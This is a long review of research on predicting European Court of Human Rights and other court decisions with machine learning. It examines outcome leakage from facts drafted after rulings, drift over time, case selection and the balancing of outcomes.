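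They then built their own dataset from the English texts of admissible cases in the Court's database on 11 September 2017. They trained a separate support vector machine for each of nine articles, balanced the outcomes, and removed the law section because it often contains the verdict. They also excluded cases in which the Court had found both a violation and no violation of the same article. Average accuracy was 75 per cent. On the three articles from the 2016 study, it was 77 per cent, based on 1,942 cases instead of 584. This was two points below the original figure, so the earlier result was not extreme for this kind of text.

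But random splitting lets a model learn from a 2015 judgment and then "predict" one from 2009. The group therefore ran a second experiment on Articles 3, 6 and 8, training models on cases up to 2013 and testing them on cases from 2014–15 and 2016–17. To see the effect of a ten-year gap, they also trained models on cases up to 2005 and tested them on cases from 2016–17. Average accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent, and the task got harder as the gap grew.

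Smaller training sets could have caused the fall in accuracy. To check, the group cut the mixed-year training data to the same size as the data up to 2013, and accuracy hardly changed. The check did not cover the ten-year gap, where the Article 3 training set shrank from 356 cases to 112, so too little data probably explains some of the fall in accuracy there.

Other researchers have been more successful at reproducing results. Steging, Renooij and Verheij reran the Groningen model on the published Groningen data in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices* and came within about four points of the original accuracy on every article. *Predicting judicial decisions* (2019) reports replicating the 2016 experiments with stricter statistics and improving on their accuracy by combining several classifiers.

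### Four different faults

The dispute over the 2016 result involves four faults that need different remedies.

Outsiders' failure to reproduce the measurement does not show that it was wrong, because the researchers drew their cases partly at random, and another draw of 80 Article 6 cases could easily move the score by several points. The remedy is to publish the case numbers and the text. With only the features, a statistician can check the classifier but cannot see which passages the word counts came from.

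Those passages matter because of extraction error. Medvedeva and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the input to the 2016 models still included the Court's arguments that referred to the outcome, and that this made the results too optimistic. Steging and colleagues likewise class the study as outcome identification because it used parts of the judgment that did not exist before the decision.

This is a fair description of the models given the law section or the full case, and probably of the topics as well. The topic with the highest weight for an Article 3 violation includes "damage", "claimed", "compensation" and "pecuniary". Those words could come from compensation claims in national courts, but the Court also uses them when it considers awarding money, which it does only after finding a violation. One of the Article 8 topics consists almost entirely of fragments of Article 8, such as "prevention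 disorder crime", and judgments usually quote the article in the law section.

If so, the error affects the headline figure of 79 per cent, which combines topics with circumstances, but not necessarily the 76 per cent for circumstances alone. Predictions from the full case, including the stray arguments, scored slightly lower than those from the circumstances, so it is hard to say how much the error affected the results. A better program for splitting judgments would fix the error.

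Drift over time can lower accuracy even when nobody has made a mistake. The law changes, new kinds of dispute arise, and old cases become a poorer guide. The Groningen date split is evidence of this. Steging and colleagues' results on a larger collection that runs to 2022 are less direct evidence. The same type of model averaged about 70 per cent over the nine articles in that collection, compared with 76 per cent on the older data, and its accuracy on Article 3 fell from 80.1 to 64.5 per cent. The researchers mixed the years in this comparison, so changes in the make-up of the collection may also be responsible. The remedy for drift is to test on later cases and keep retraining.

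Splitting cases by date does nothing to prevent leakage, and the 2019 dataset from Chalkidis and colleagues is an example. Its raw text and facts-only input deal with reproduction and extraction, and its later test years make the test sensitive to drift. Their best model, a version of the BERT language model adapted to long documents, still reached a macro-F1 of 82.0. But the facts came from the judgments, so an unknown amount of that score may be due to leakage.

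The faults can also interact. If a model relies on drafting habits that give away the result, and the Court's drafters change those habits, its accuracy on later cases will fall. Some of what looks like drift in the law could therefore be a change in drafting. The date-split results cannot show whether this happened.

### A change of view at Groningen

The Groningen group once defended the text it now criticises. In their 2020 paper, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling considered the objection that a judgment might omit facts that had turned out to be irrelevant. They rejected it, arguing that the Court lists the facts when it communicates the case to the government, so they are available, and remain unchanged, for several years before the judgment.

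This treats the communicated case and the judgment as the same document. The communicated case exists years before the judgment, but the judgment contains new text, and many applications never have a communicated case.

A year later, Medvedeva and a partly different set of co-authors took the opposite view, warning that a drafter's knowledge of the outcome may influence how the facts are described. After an experiment that matched the two documents case by case, they suggested that the final ruling does affect the wording. They also stopped counting the 2020 date-split experiment as forecasting, because its text was written after the decision.

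The change was incomplete, because the 2021 paper still cites the earlier argument that the facts may have been available before the outcome. It does so to explain why the facts section is the right part of a judgment to compare with a communicated case. Steging and colleagues (2023) show the same uncertainty. They treat the procedure and the facts as known before a case is tried, but then warn that these texts may contain information that was not available then. The warning is the safer position, because they had only the published judgments to work from.

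### How far the problem spread

To find out how common the practice was, Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 English-language papers that were published between 2014 and August 2023 and claimed to predict court decisions. Of these, 78 used Chinese cases and at least 27 used cases from the Strasbourg court. Only 12 papers used data suitable for predicting a future decision, and only 7 of those used text. Most of the other 5 relied on coded variables, such as those that experts record for US Supreme Court cases. Three more papers might have qualified, but their data were private, so nobody could check.

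The 12 papers covered nine courts and reported accuracies between 56 and 79 per cent. Two other papers in the survey reported 98 per cent for Strasbourg and 99 per cent for French courts. These higher scores look inflated, and some may come from verdicts left in the text. But the gap does not measure the effect of leakage, because the papers deal with different courts and different questions. The count of 12 is approximate because Medvedeva and McBride had to rely on each paper's description of its own data.

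Still, the proportion is so small that a few misclassified papers would not change the conclusion. The survey also helps explain why the practice persisted. Well-known benchmarks such as LexGLUE and CAIL2018 supply judgment text in a convenient form, and a researcher who uses harder and more realistic data will report a lower score than everyone else. Medvedeva and McBride think this competition over scores discourages people from publishing the more useful work.

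### Whether categorisation is enough

The best defence of the other papers is that classifying decided cases is worthwhile in itself. Machine learning researchers use "prediction" for any guess about an item the model has not seen, even if the answer has been public for years, so in that sense a model that classifies old judgments does predict. Medvedeva and colleagues themselves accept that such a model may help to identify the factors and arguments that matter to a court. That could be useful to a legal historian, even though an applicant cannot use the model to forecast a case.

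Medvedeva and McBride are not satisfied with this. They say the problem is more fundamental than vocabulary, because the papers promise a tool for lawyers, who can already learn how a decided case ended by reading the judgment.

The defence holds for some of the papers' claims but not for others. Aletras and colleagues proposed that their system could help the Court prioritise new applications and could encourage people put off by the long delays. Chalkidis and colleagues wrote in 2019 that lawyers could use such models to estimate the likelihood of winning. These uses all involve undecided cases, so the models need to be tested on material written before the decision. The Groningen group was more careful in 2020, stating that it did not claim to be able to predict the outcome for a potential victim who came to it with a complaint.

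Chalkidis and colleagues also suggested that human rights organisations could use the models to look for bias in past decisions. Categorisation is a reasonable tool for this, and they tried a version of it. They replaced names, places and similar details with neutral tags and retrained their models, a test that can be run on the judgments without the original application forms. The best model's macro-F1 fell from 82.0 to 80.1, and another's from 80.5 to 80.2, so most of the performance did not depend on those details.

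But leakage limits even this kind of research when the question is about causes. A model may give a fact a high weight because the fact persuaded the judges, or because the drafter kept it in to support a conclusion already reached on other grounds. The judgment would read the same in both cases, so a scholar can safely use such a model to study how the Court writes about violations, but needs other evidence to show why it finds them.

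Aletras and Tsarapatsanis, a legal scholar, both worked on the 2016 paper and later joined Chalkidis and others in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), which predicts which articles the applicant alleges were violated instead of the Court's decisions. The facts still come from judgments, but the applicant makes the allegations at the start of the case, so the answer depends much less on the verdict. Chalkidis and his co-authors describe predicting the decision itself as "much more difficult" and say that it "vastly relies on case law". This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 suggestion that judges respond more to facts than to legal reasons.

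Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) also defended the field's freedom to do this research in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, a response to critics of a system that predicted Chinese prison terms. They argue that research should go ahead unless the risk of harm is real and significant, and that a speculative chance of misuse is not enough to stop it. This is a partial answer to Pasquale and Cashwell's worries about triage, though the paper does not mention them or discuss who wrote the facts. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras object to condemning research on grounds other than accepted methodological ones, so their argument could not settle whether a model's input already reflects the verdict, which is a question of method.

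## Facts written after the decision

Pasquale and Cashwell suspected judges of picking facts to suit a result, but they had no measurements. Legal scholars have explained how this can happen even when a judge is honest. In 2021 a group at Groningen tried to measure it by classifying the same cases twice, once from a text written before the decision and once from a text written after it.

### How a verdict gets into the facts

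Suppose a man complains that two officers beat him in a police station, and the officers say he fell down the stairs. The file also contains a doctor's note about bruises on his back, a bar receipt from the same evening, a letter about the food in the cells, and records showing the prosecutor took fourteen months to question the officers.

The court must decide what happened before it can write the facts section. If it believes the man, it will write that the officers struck him and that they "alleged" he fell on the stairs. If it believes the officers, it may simply write that he fell.

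Next, the court cuts the facts it did not need. It leaves out the letter about the food whichever way it decides. It keeps the bar receipt if it thinks the man was drunk and probably fell, but leaves it out if it thinks the officers beat him, since his being drunk would not excuse the beating.

The drafter then expands the account of whatever decided the case. Suppose the court finds the beating unproven but condemns the State for its slow investigation. The fourteen months that took up one line of the man's complaint now fill several paragraphs, with a date for every letter the prosecutor left unanswered. Finally, the drafter checks the facts against the court's reasons, adds any facts the reasons rely on and trims those that fit poorly with them. The finished account can be entirely true without mentioning the outcome.

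Leubsdorf (2001), in *The Structure of Judicial Opinions*, traces this to the demands of storytelling. Readers expect earlier events in a story to cause later ones, and the ending to suit what came before. In an opinion the ending is the ruling, so the facts have to lead up to it. Leubsdorf adds that the wish to justify or condemn what a party did is one reason the people in opinions tend to be flat characters. Judges and lawyers also see new disputes through templates from old opinions, such as the typical way to make a contract or cause an injury. If that is right, some of the shaping happens while judges are still deciding, so drafting the facts before the vote would not prevent it.

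The procedure affects how much the facts reveal about the outcome. American juries rarely state which facts they found, so a court reviewing a verdict assumes the version most favourable to the winner that the evidence and the judge's instructions allow. The facts in its opinion therefore lean towards whoever won the trial. This is harmless in a test about the appeal, where the jury's verdict is already known, but it would give away the answer in a test about the trial. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a complaint at the start of a case, the judge may assume for that ruling that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The facts then favour the plaintiff whichever way the judge rules, so their slant reveals little.

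### Two opinions on one record

When a court splits, the majority and the dissenting judges write about the same record with different results in mind, which is the closest thing to one case decided both ways. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), which Leubsdorf cites, the US Supreme Court described the defendant's misdeeds at length in upholding his conviction, while Justice Scalia left the facts out of his dissent entirely.

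Leubsdorf finds a similar contrast in cases about police methods. A judge who upholds the conviction tells a detective story from the viewpoint of the officer who finds the proof. A judge who would reverse it writes something closer to Kafka's *The Trial*, about a defendant whom the police manipulate into confessing. In *Commonwealth v. Mahnke*, a 1975 Massachusetts case, the court's opinion gives one account and Justice Kaplan's dissent gives another.

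These pairs are suggestive but not conclusive. A dissenting judge may skip the facts to save space because the opinion they are replying to has already set them out. The cause can also run the other way, since a judge who sees a frightened suspect in the record may vote to reverse for that reason. The habits also have exceptions. A graphic account of the crime at the start of an opinion usually makes later complaints about the police seem minor, but in *Chambers v. Florida* (1940) it strengthened the description of police excesses that followed.

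Leubsdorf chose the examples to illustrate an argument, and doubts that most opinions are coherent enough for their style to reveal much. That matters less for a classifier than for a literary critic, because a classifier can combine faint tendencies across thousands of cases. The essay is mainly about Anglo-American appeal courts. France's Court of Cassation gives so few facts that readers often need a published note on the decision to find out what happened.

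Later authors state the point more firmly, but without better evidence. Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Lawyering Matter?* that critics see published facts as selective summaries "tailored for consistency with the decision". They did not test this claim, but Medvedeva and McBride quote their sentence as a factual description of what judgments contain.

### The matched experiment

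Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues ran the test in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights*. They downloaded the court's communicated cases and final decisions in English, matched them by application number and kept only the disputes that had both, so the two sets of texts covered the same disputes.

A case counted as a "violation" if the Court had found a breach of at least one article of the Convention. It counted as "no violation" if the Court had found no breach, or had rejected the application as inadmissible after looking at its merits. When the Court had split one communicated case into several or merged several into one, the researchers picked one at random so that each dispute appeared once.

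The researchers trained every model twice, once on communicated cases and once on the facts sections of final decisions. They tested each version on the same kind of text from a later year. For the 2019 test, the training cases ran from 2000 to 2018. They balanced the training sets by dropping the older violation cases.

The simplest of the three models was a support vector machine (SVM) that used sequences of one to five words. H-BERT, a hierarchical version of the BERT language model, encodes each fact separately and then combines the encodings. In this experiment, its input was limited to the first eight facts, with up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each. LEGAL-BERT, which was pre-trained on legal texts, used the first 512 tokens.

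In the table of macro-F1 scores below, the first figure in each pair is for communicated cases and the second for final decisions.

| Test year | Training cases | Test cases | SVM | H-BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 640 | 447 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.82 |
| 2017 | 976 | 503 | 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.64 / 0.84 |
| 2018 | 1,386 | 519 | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.83 | 0.64 / 0.86 |
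| 2019 | 1,806 | 540 | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.90 |
| 2020 | 2,264 | 509 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

The highest scores are from 2019, when H-BERT reached 0.92 on final decisions and 0.64 on communicated cases. It got about 500 of the 540 cases right from the later text and about 350 from the earlier text. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 311 cases.

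From 2016 to 2019 the gap averaged about 0.13 for the SVM, 0.20 for H-BERT and 0.24 for LEGAL-BERT. The BERT models clearly beat the SVM on final decisions, but on communicated cases they did no better or only slightly better. The information that gave them their advantage on final decisions was mostly absent from the earlier text.

Facts sections averaged about 2,000 words and communicated cases about 1,800, so the extra text might have raised the scores on facts sections. It could not have affected the BERT models much, since they cut long texts short. For the SVM, Medvedeva and colleagues removed facts from the middle of each final decision until it was about as long as the matching communicated case. The score fell only slightly for 2018, from 0.78 to 0.77, and for 2020, from 0.62 to 0.61. For 2019 it rose from 0.79 to 0.83. The researchers concluded that the ruling affects how the Court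 formulates the facts.

The 2020 results do not fit this pattern. H-BERT did better on communicated cases than on final decisions, LEGAL-BERT did equally well on both, and the SVM's advantage on final decisions nearly disappeared, even though the models had more training data than in any other year. All six accuracies were below the 67 per cent that always answering "violation" would have scored.

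Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a cause. The cases matched those from earlier years in length, vocabulary, format and spread across countries. The Court had adopted no new policy and had judged only 4 per cent fewer cases. The researchers eventually called 2020 an anomaly.

On final decisions, H-BERT recognised 92 per cent of no-violation cases in both 2019 and 2020, but the share of violations it recognised fell from 93 per cent to 38. Its score on communicated cases fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, so the disputes themselves had probably not become much harder. More likely, the text of the violation judgments had changed in some way that the checks missed.

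### What the gap proves

The length control rules out one explanation for the gap but leaves others. The most obvious is that communicated cases lack the government's side, so final decisions contain better evidence whether or not anyone slanted them. Medvedeva and colleagues see a sign of this in the forecasts, which identified violations better than non-violations. For 2019, the SVM's F1 was 0.73 for violations and 0.57 for non-violations. Part of that difference arises because violations were also more common in the test data, and F1 tends to be higher for the more common outcome.

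A more troubling explanation is that the classifier may be identifying the type of document. All the violations come from judgments, whereas some of the "no violation" cases come from admissibility decisions. Treating these as clear-cut non-violations is legally reasonable, but if admissibility decisions have their own stock phrases or layout, a classifier can use those to predict "no violation" without using the facts of the dispute. The communicated cases offer no such clue, because the Court wrote them before anyone knew which type of document would end the case. Medvedeva and colleagues do not report how many of the no-violation cases were inadmissible, and they did not repeat the experiment on judgments alone, so they have not excluded this explanation.

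There are some grounds for suspicion. LEGAL-BERT scored 0.90 for 2019 after reading perhaps the first fifth of an average facts section, and the researchers say the opening facts are mostly about the procedure and the applicant. The SVM's 100 most heavily weighted features averaged 2.5 words in final decisions, compared with 1.4 in communicated cases, where it favoured single words and pairs such as "public prosecutor". A model that was picking up on formulas would be expected to rely on longer phrases.

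The Groningen group's earlier date-split experiment suggests the same thing. It used only admissible cases, and its accuracy was close to the forecasts' scores on communicated cases and well below the SVM's scores on final decisions for 2016 and 2017. The comparison is rough because the earlier models each handled only one article of the Convention.

None of this is proof, because drafting with hindsight could also produce formulas. If document type explains part of the gap, that part is still outcome leakage, since the outcome determined which document the facts came from. But it would not support Medvedeva and colleagues' conclusion that drafters slant the facts. They released their data, so another team could rerun the comparison without the inadmissible cases.

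The forecasts scored lower even though they had one advantage. The communicated text included the Court's revealing questions to the government, while the models trained on final decisions were given only the facts.

The best-supported result is therefore that forecast scores stayed between 0.57 and 0.67 over five years and three models. This result applies to the models of 2021. Current models can read a whole document and follow its argument, and they might forecast outcomes from communicated cases more accurately than H-BERT, which used only the first eight facts. A fair test would need cases decided after the current models' training data ended.

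### Briefs, complaints and lower-court rulings

Other forecasts from pre-decision material have mostly scored in the same range. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest accuracy for Strasbourg, 75 per cent. It describes a website that retrains its model every month and predicts that month's decisions from communicated cases. The training data also included the facts sections of cases that the Court had never communicated, which is not a problem as long as every test text predates its decision.

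COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, an assessment by a research project on law and computing, found that the accuracy of the site's predictions varied widely from month to month. It also notes that the site publishes each prediction only after the judgment is out and cannot cover applications that the Court never communicates.

Briefs are the written arguments that lawyers file before a ruling. Tippett and colleagues studied them in 444 American federal employment cases in which one side had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. They counted each motion as won or lost and left out mixed results. They scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

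Their best model grouped briefs by the precedents they cited and scored 0.477. But employers had filed 98 per cent of the motions and judges had granted 76 per cent of those, so a rule that the side making the motion always wins scored slightly higher, at 0.481. Applying that rule requires knowing only which side wrote each brief. When the researchers looked at the two sides separately, the model's score fell to 0.177 for briefs supporting a motion and 0.189 for those opposing one. Medvedeva and McBride list the 0.48 score among the field's genuine forecasts without mentioning this baseline.

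A complaint, which opens a lawsuit, is written even earlier. For *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) collected about 10,800 complaints from American class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. They gave models the plaintiffs' facts and allegations and left out the background on the parties. The best model reached 66.8 per cent accuracy on a nearly balanced dataset.

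They also gave 200 of the complaints to final-year law students and legal experts from their own company. These readers got 53 per cent right, which is indistinguishable from chance on a sample of that size. They got 60 per cent right on the cases where they felt confident. A Longformer, a language model for long texts, scored 63 and 67 per cent on the same two sets, although it processed only the first 2,048 tokens.

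Semo and colleagues contrast this with an Indian study by Malik and colleagues, in which five legal experts who had read the court's own account of the facts and its considerations agreed with the judges in 94 per cent of cases. The courts and questions differ too much for the 41-point gap to measure leakage, but it does show that finding the outcome in a judgment is much easier than predicting it from a complaint.

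The class-action scores are a poor measure of how well models and lawyers predict judges' decisions. Settlements make up 49 per cent of the dataset and count as wins for the plaintiff. Unopposed dismissals make up another 42 per cent and count as losses. Judges dismissed only 7 per cent of the complaints at the defendant's request. The models and lawyers were therefore mostly guessing whether the parties would settle, which depends on money and patience as well as law. Another study of American complaints, by McConnell and colleagues, did try to predict rulings on motions, and Medvedeva and McBride give its accuracy as 61 per cent.

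Lower-court rulings can help separate the explanations of the Strasbourg gap, because the judge heard both sides and settled the facts without knowing how the appeal would end. If predictions from communicated cases are poor mainly because those texts are one-sided, predictions from lower-court rulings should be much better. The few results give little sign of this. Waltl and colleagues reported an average F-score of 0.57 for German tax appeals. For Brazilian federal appeals, Jacob de Menezes-Neto and Clementino reported a Matthews coefficient of 0.37, which would mean an accuracy of about 68 per cent on balanced data. Appeals may simply be harder to predict, because losing parties tend to appeal when they think they can win.

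Branting and colleagues predicted whether the bar association would investigate a misconduct complaint against an American lawyer or close the file. According to Medvedeva and colleagues' summary, the text of the complaint gave a weighted F1 of at most 0.52, and adding details such as the lawyer's record raised it only to 0.55. Adding the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70.

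Those codes existed before the decision, so a forecaster may use them. But a trained person had read the complaint and sorted it into the association's categories, and the jump in the score reflects that person's work. Forecasts from the Strasbourg court's communicated cases also get some of this help, because court staff summarize the applicant's papers in a uniform format. Medvedeva and colleagues expect forecasting from less processed material to be even harder.

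### Inferring the judge's findings

A lawyer who has only the evidence can guess what facts the judge will find and apply the law to them. Liu and colleagues turned this into a task for language models, called Legal Fact Prediction. One system, f, takes the plaintiff's claims C and the list of evidence Z and predicts the facts the judge will establish, f(C,Z). A second system, g, uses the claims and the predicted facts to predict the ruling on each claim, g(C, f(C,Z)). In their experiments, g also received the original evidence.

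Their data came from 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, including unpaid wages, leases and inheritance. The court could support each claim fully, partly or not at all, and always answering "fully" would be right 38.7 per cent of the time. Four general-purpose models averaged 46.7 per cent from the evidence alone, 48.2 per cent with the predicted facts added, and 50.5 per cent with the facts in the judgment. The predicted facts therefore closed less than half the gap. Two smaller models trained specifically on law did worse with the predicted facts than without them.

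The judge's findings added an average of only 2.3 points in cases where the two sides had filed competing evidence, but 5.9 points where the defendant had filed nothing. If the findings helped mainly by settling conflicts, the larger gain should have been in the cases with competing evidence. The models may have been too weak to use the findings in complicated disputes. Much of the benefit may also come from the judge's choice of what to mention, which reveals as much about the outcome in a one-sided case as in a contested one.

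The order of the evidence also affected the predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose outright in 1.8 per cent of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18.4 per cent when the defendant's came last. Plaintiffs actually lost outright in 17.2 per cent of cases. Any test built from evidence lists has to put the evidence in some order, and a list taken from a judgment may follow the judge's order.

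Collenette and colleagues instead leave the findings to the user. Their decision tree for Strasbourg cases on the right to a fair trial works out the result from the user's answers to a series of questions about the case. Medvedeva and McBride object that only a judge can answer some of these questions with authority, so the user has to supply part of the decision that the system is supposed to predict.

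### Variables coded after the decision

Forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions don't use judgment text, but hindsight may still affect them. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) predicted about 70 per cent of the Court's decisions correctly, using variables from a public database in which legal experts describe each case under some 240 headings. Medvedeva and colleagues accept this as forecasting because the variables were in principle available before the Court ruled, but they also mention that the experts fill them in shortly after the case.

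Whether this matters depends on the variable. The name of the lower court is the same no matter who records it or when, but the entry for the main legal issue can depend on whether the person recording it has read the ruling. Suppose a protester's appeal raises both free speech and a missed deadline, and the Court decides it on the deadline. An expert who has read the opinion will probably enter "procedure", while one who had seen only the briefs might have entered "free speech". A model that learns that the Court tends to reject appeals about procedure would then be using a label that partly depends on the ruling.

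The experts need not have done anything wrong, and the effect may be small. An accuracy of 70 per cent is in line with the better forecasts for other courts, which suggests that hindsight is not inflating it greatly. Kaufman and colleagues reached 74 per cent by adding the oral arguments, which the Court hears before it decides, but they also kept the coded variables. A second team could test how much the timing matters by coding a few hundred pending cases from the briefs and comparing its entries with the database after the rulings.

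## How the selection of cases encodes the answer

Even if every court wrote its facts section before the judges voted, the choice of cases could still reveal the answers. A dispute becomes a test item only after passing several filters. The parties may settle, the court may reject the claim without examining it, and a higher court may choose which appeals to hear. Some decisions are never published, or are published only in a language the researchers do not collect. The researchers then discard some of the remaining cases, often to balance the outcomes.

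Most of these filters change how often each side wins, which is not a leak in itself. If a court hears only strong claims, claimants will win most of the cases in a test, but a model still has to work out which ones they lost. The model's score may not carry over to the weak claims the court turned away. Selection leaks the answer when a dataset mixes cases that arrived by different routes, the route depended on the outcome, and the text reveals the route.

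### Which disputes go to trial

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein argued that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, because parties tend to settle when both can foresee the result. Klerman and Lee explain the model and review forty years of work on it in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025).

Take negligence. The model places each dispute on a line according to how careless the defendant was. The law sets a point on that line, and the plaintiff wins every case at or beyond it. Both sides know the legal standard, but each can only estimate where their own case lies, with errors that follow a bell curve. From these estimates, the plaintiff puts the chance of a win for the plaintiff at P₁, and the defendant puts it at P₂. They go to trial if

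P₁ − P₂ > (C − S)/J

where C is the combined cost of a trial, S is the combined cost of settling, and J is the damages at stake.

Suppose the damages are $100,000 and a trial costs $30,000 more than a settlement. The two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does. If the plaintiff's estimate of the facts falls exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff sees a 50 per cent chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower sees a 16 per cent chance. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both estimates move two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the chances become about 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the parties settle, although they disagree about the facts just as much as before.

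Trials therefore come mostly from close cases. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the tried cases fall closer to the legal standard, with about half on each side, so the plaintiffs' success rate approaches 50 per cent. This holds only if both sides have the same amount at stake and equally good information, are indifferent to risk, and settle whenever some amount would suit them both.

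The 50 per cent prediction has not held up well. Priest and Klein supported it with graphs, and a formal proof came only in 2016. Other economists object that one side often knows more than the other. A doctor who knows the operation went wrong will accept a settlement offer that a blameless doctor would refuse, so the doctors who go to trial win more often than not. Shavell proved that any success rate is possible in a model of this kind. The prediction also depends on nearly all cases settling. Priest and Klein inferred a settlement rate of 99 per cent from an American trial rate of 1 per cent, but judges dispose of many cases on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds, and say the rate is often 20 per cent or lower elsewhere. Chang and Hubbard, in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, point out that most tests of the model have used American data.

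The broader claim, that tried cases are unrepresentative, has much better support. Studdert and Mello had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the others. If half of all claims involved an error, only about 30 per cent of tried claims would. However, Helland, Klerman and Lee found that settlements in New York City contingent-fee cases closely matched the expected value of trial awards, which suggests little or no selection.

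Easy disputes tend to settle, so a benchmark built from trial judgments probably omits many of them. A model that gets 70 per cent of the judgments right might do much better on the disputes lawyers see every day, or much worse if it has learned patterns that hold only in close cases. But settlement alone does not help a model tell winners from losers, because every case in the collection failed to settle.

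### Appeals and publication

Appeal courts that choose their cases can produce lopsided results. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), always guessing "reverse" matches 63 per cent of US Supreme Court outcomes, because the Court selects most of the cases it reviews. Katz and colleagues reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy, which is about 20 points better than a coin toss but only about 7 points better than this rule, though the 63 and 70 per cent figures may not cover the same years.

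Selection can also create a correlation that does not exist among disputes in general. Suppose a supreme court accepts an appeal either because the ruling below looks wrong or because the issue matters nationally. Among the accepted appeals, the court will uphold the nationally important ones more often, because it accepted most of the others for looking wrong. A model could then treat national importance as a sign that the ruling will stand, even though importance has no bearing on who is right. This shortcut would fail at a court that takes every appeal. It is not a leak, however, because the importance of the issue was clear before the decision, and a forecaster could fairly use it.

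Publication adds another filter. Chinese courts published their rulings selectively until 1 January 2014, when new rules required them to put most rulings online. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in language models' legal judgments, therefore repeats its analysis without cases filed before that date. Selection may still be a problem, since *ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing Chinese judgments, lists unpublished cases as a possible source of bias. Strasbourg research also filters by language, since both the 2016 study and the Groningen group's 2020 study used only English texts. These gaps make a score less informative about the missing cases, but they leak an answer only if something in the published texts indicates how they were selected.

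### The Strasbourg figures

In 2020, the European Court of Human Rights disposed of 39,190 applications and decided 1,901 of them (4.9 per cent) by judgment. A test built from judgments therefore could not include the rest.

Not all of the other 37,289 applications were hopeless. The European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2020* divides them into 32,232 inadmissible applications, 3,280 struck out, 1,375 friendly settlements and 402 unilateral declarations, in which the government offers terms without the applicant's agreement. Settlements and declarations together removed 1,777 applications, nearly as many as the Court judged. If governments mainly offer terms when they expect to lose, these procedures remove strong claims, in addition to the weak ones rejected as inadmissible.

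The Court joined many of the 1,901 applications and delivered 871 judgments. It found at least one violation in 762 of them and none in 84. (Medvedeva and colleagues mistakenly give 762 as the total number of cases.) Always answering "violation" would therefore have been right for about 90 per cent of these 846 judgments. Yet the Court found a violation in fewer than 5 per cent of all the applications it disposed of that year.

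The share can be much higher than 5 per cent. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), judgments covered 29 per cent of the applications decided in 2024 and 18 per cent in 2025. Most of these applications were joined cases before three-judge committees, and the Court delivered 1,102 judgments in 2024 and 914 in 2025. In all three years, the number of judgments, which is what matters to a dataset builder, was between 2 and 3 per cent of the number of applications decided.

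### Balancing the outcomes

Researchers often respond to lopsided outcomes by discarding cases. The Groningen group's data on Article 13 of the Convention, the right to an effective remedy, contained 1,230 cases with a violation and 170 without. Always answering "violation" would be right in 1,230 of 1,400 cases, or 88 per cent. If researchers keep all 170 cases without a violation and a random 170 with one, the same answer is right in only 50 per cent of cases, but they lose 1,060 cases.

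This is a sensible way to test whether a text contains any useful signal, but the score does not measure how well the model would do on the court's own mix of cases. Suppose a model recognises 75 per cent of violations and 75 per cent of non-violations. It scores 75 per cent on both the balanced set and the original 1,400 cases, but always answering "violation" would score 88 per cent on the original cases. About 128 of the model's "no violation" answers on those cases would be right and 308 would be wrong.

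Balancing the cases can also introduce a clue to the answer if the builder doesn't remove cases at random. For their later forecasting experiment, the Groningen group balanced the training data by dropping the older violation cases. The oldest remaining cases were then disproportionately non-violations, so an early date in the text could signal "no violation". Since all the test cases came from later years, this clue would not have raised the scores and might have lowered them.

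Balancing also requires more non-violations, which are scarce among Strasbourg judgments. One way to find more is to count inadmissible applications as "no violation". This label is often legally wrong, because the Court may reject an application without considering whether the State violated anyone's rights, either because it was late or because the applicant had not tried the national courts. Labeling them this way also makes the answer correlate with the type of document.

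### Traces of the inadmissible cases

Many cases in the 2016 study oddly lack a law section, which may be a result of this practice. Aletras and colleagues report that the section is missing from 162 of their 250 Article 3 cases, 52 of their 80 Article 6 cases and 146 of their 254 Article 8 cases. They explain that this happens when the Court finds a case inadmissible, which they treat as a non-violation. They also write that all their cases had passed the first admissibility stage. Both statements can be true, because single judges reject most inadmissible applications without publishing a decision, while some later rejections by committees and chambers appear in the Court's database.

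But inadmissibility cannot explain all the missing sections. Half the cases in each set were violations, so there were only 125 non-violations under Article 3, 40 under Article 6 and 127 under Article 8. Even if every one of them lacked a law section, 37, 12 and 19 violation cases, respectively, must have lacked one too. The Court does not find a violation without giving legal reasons, so the program that split the judgments into sections probably missed some of the headings.

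The accuracy figures suggest that such errors were common. If every non-violation had lacked a law section, the rule "no section, no violation" would have been right in 85 per cent of cases for Articles 3 and 6 and 93 per cent for Article 8. A linear classifier gives every empty text the same answer, so it should have learned this rule easily. But the classifier given the law sections averaged only 62 per cent accuracy, so the missing sections were probably spread across both outcomes, which would make them a weak clue to the answer.

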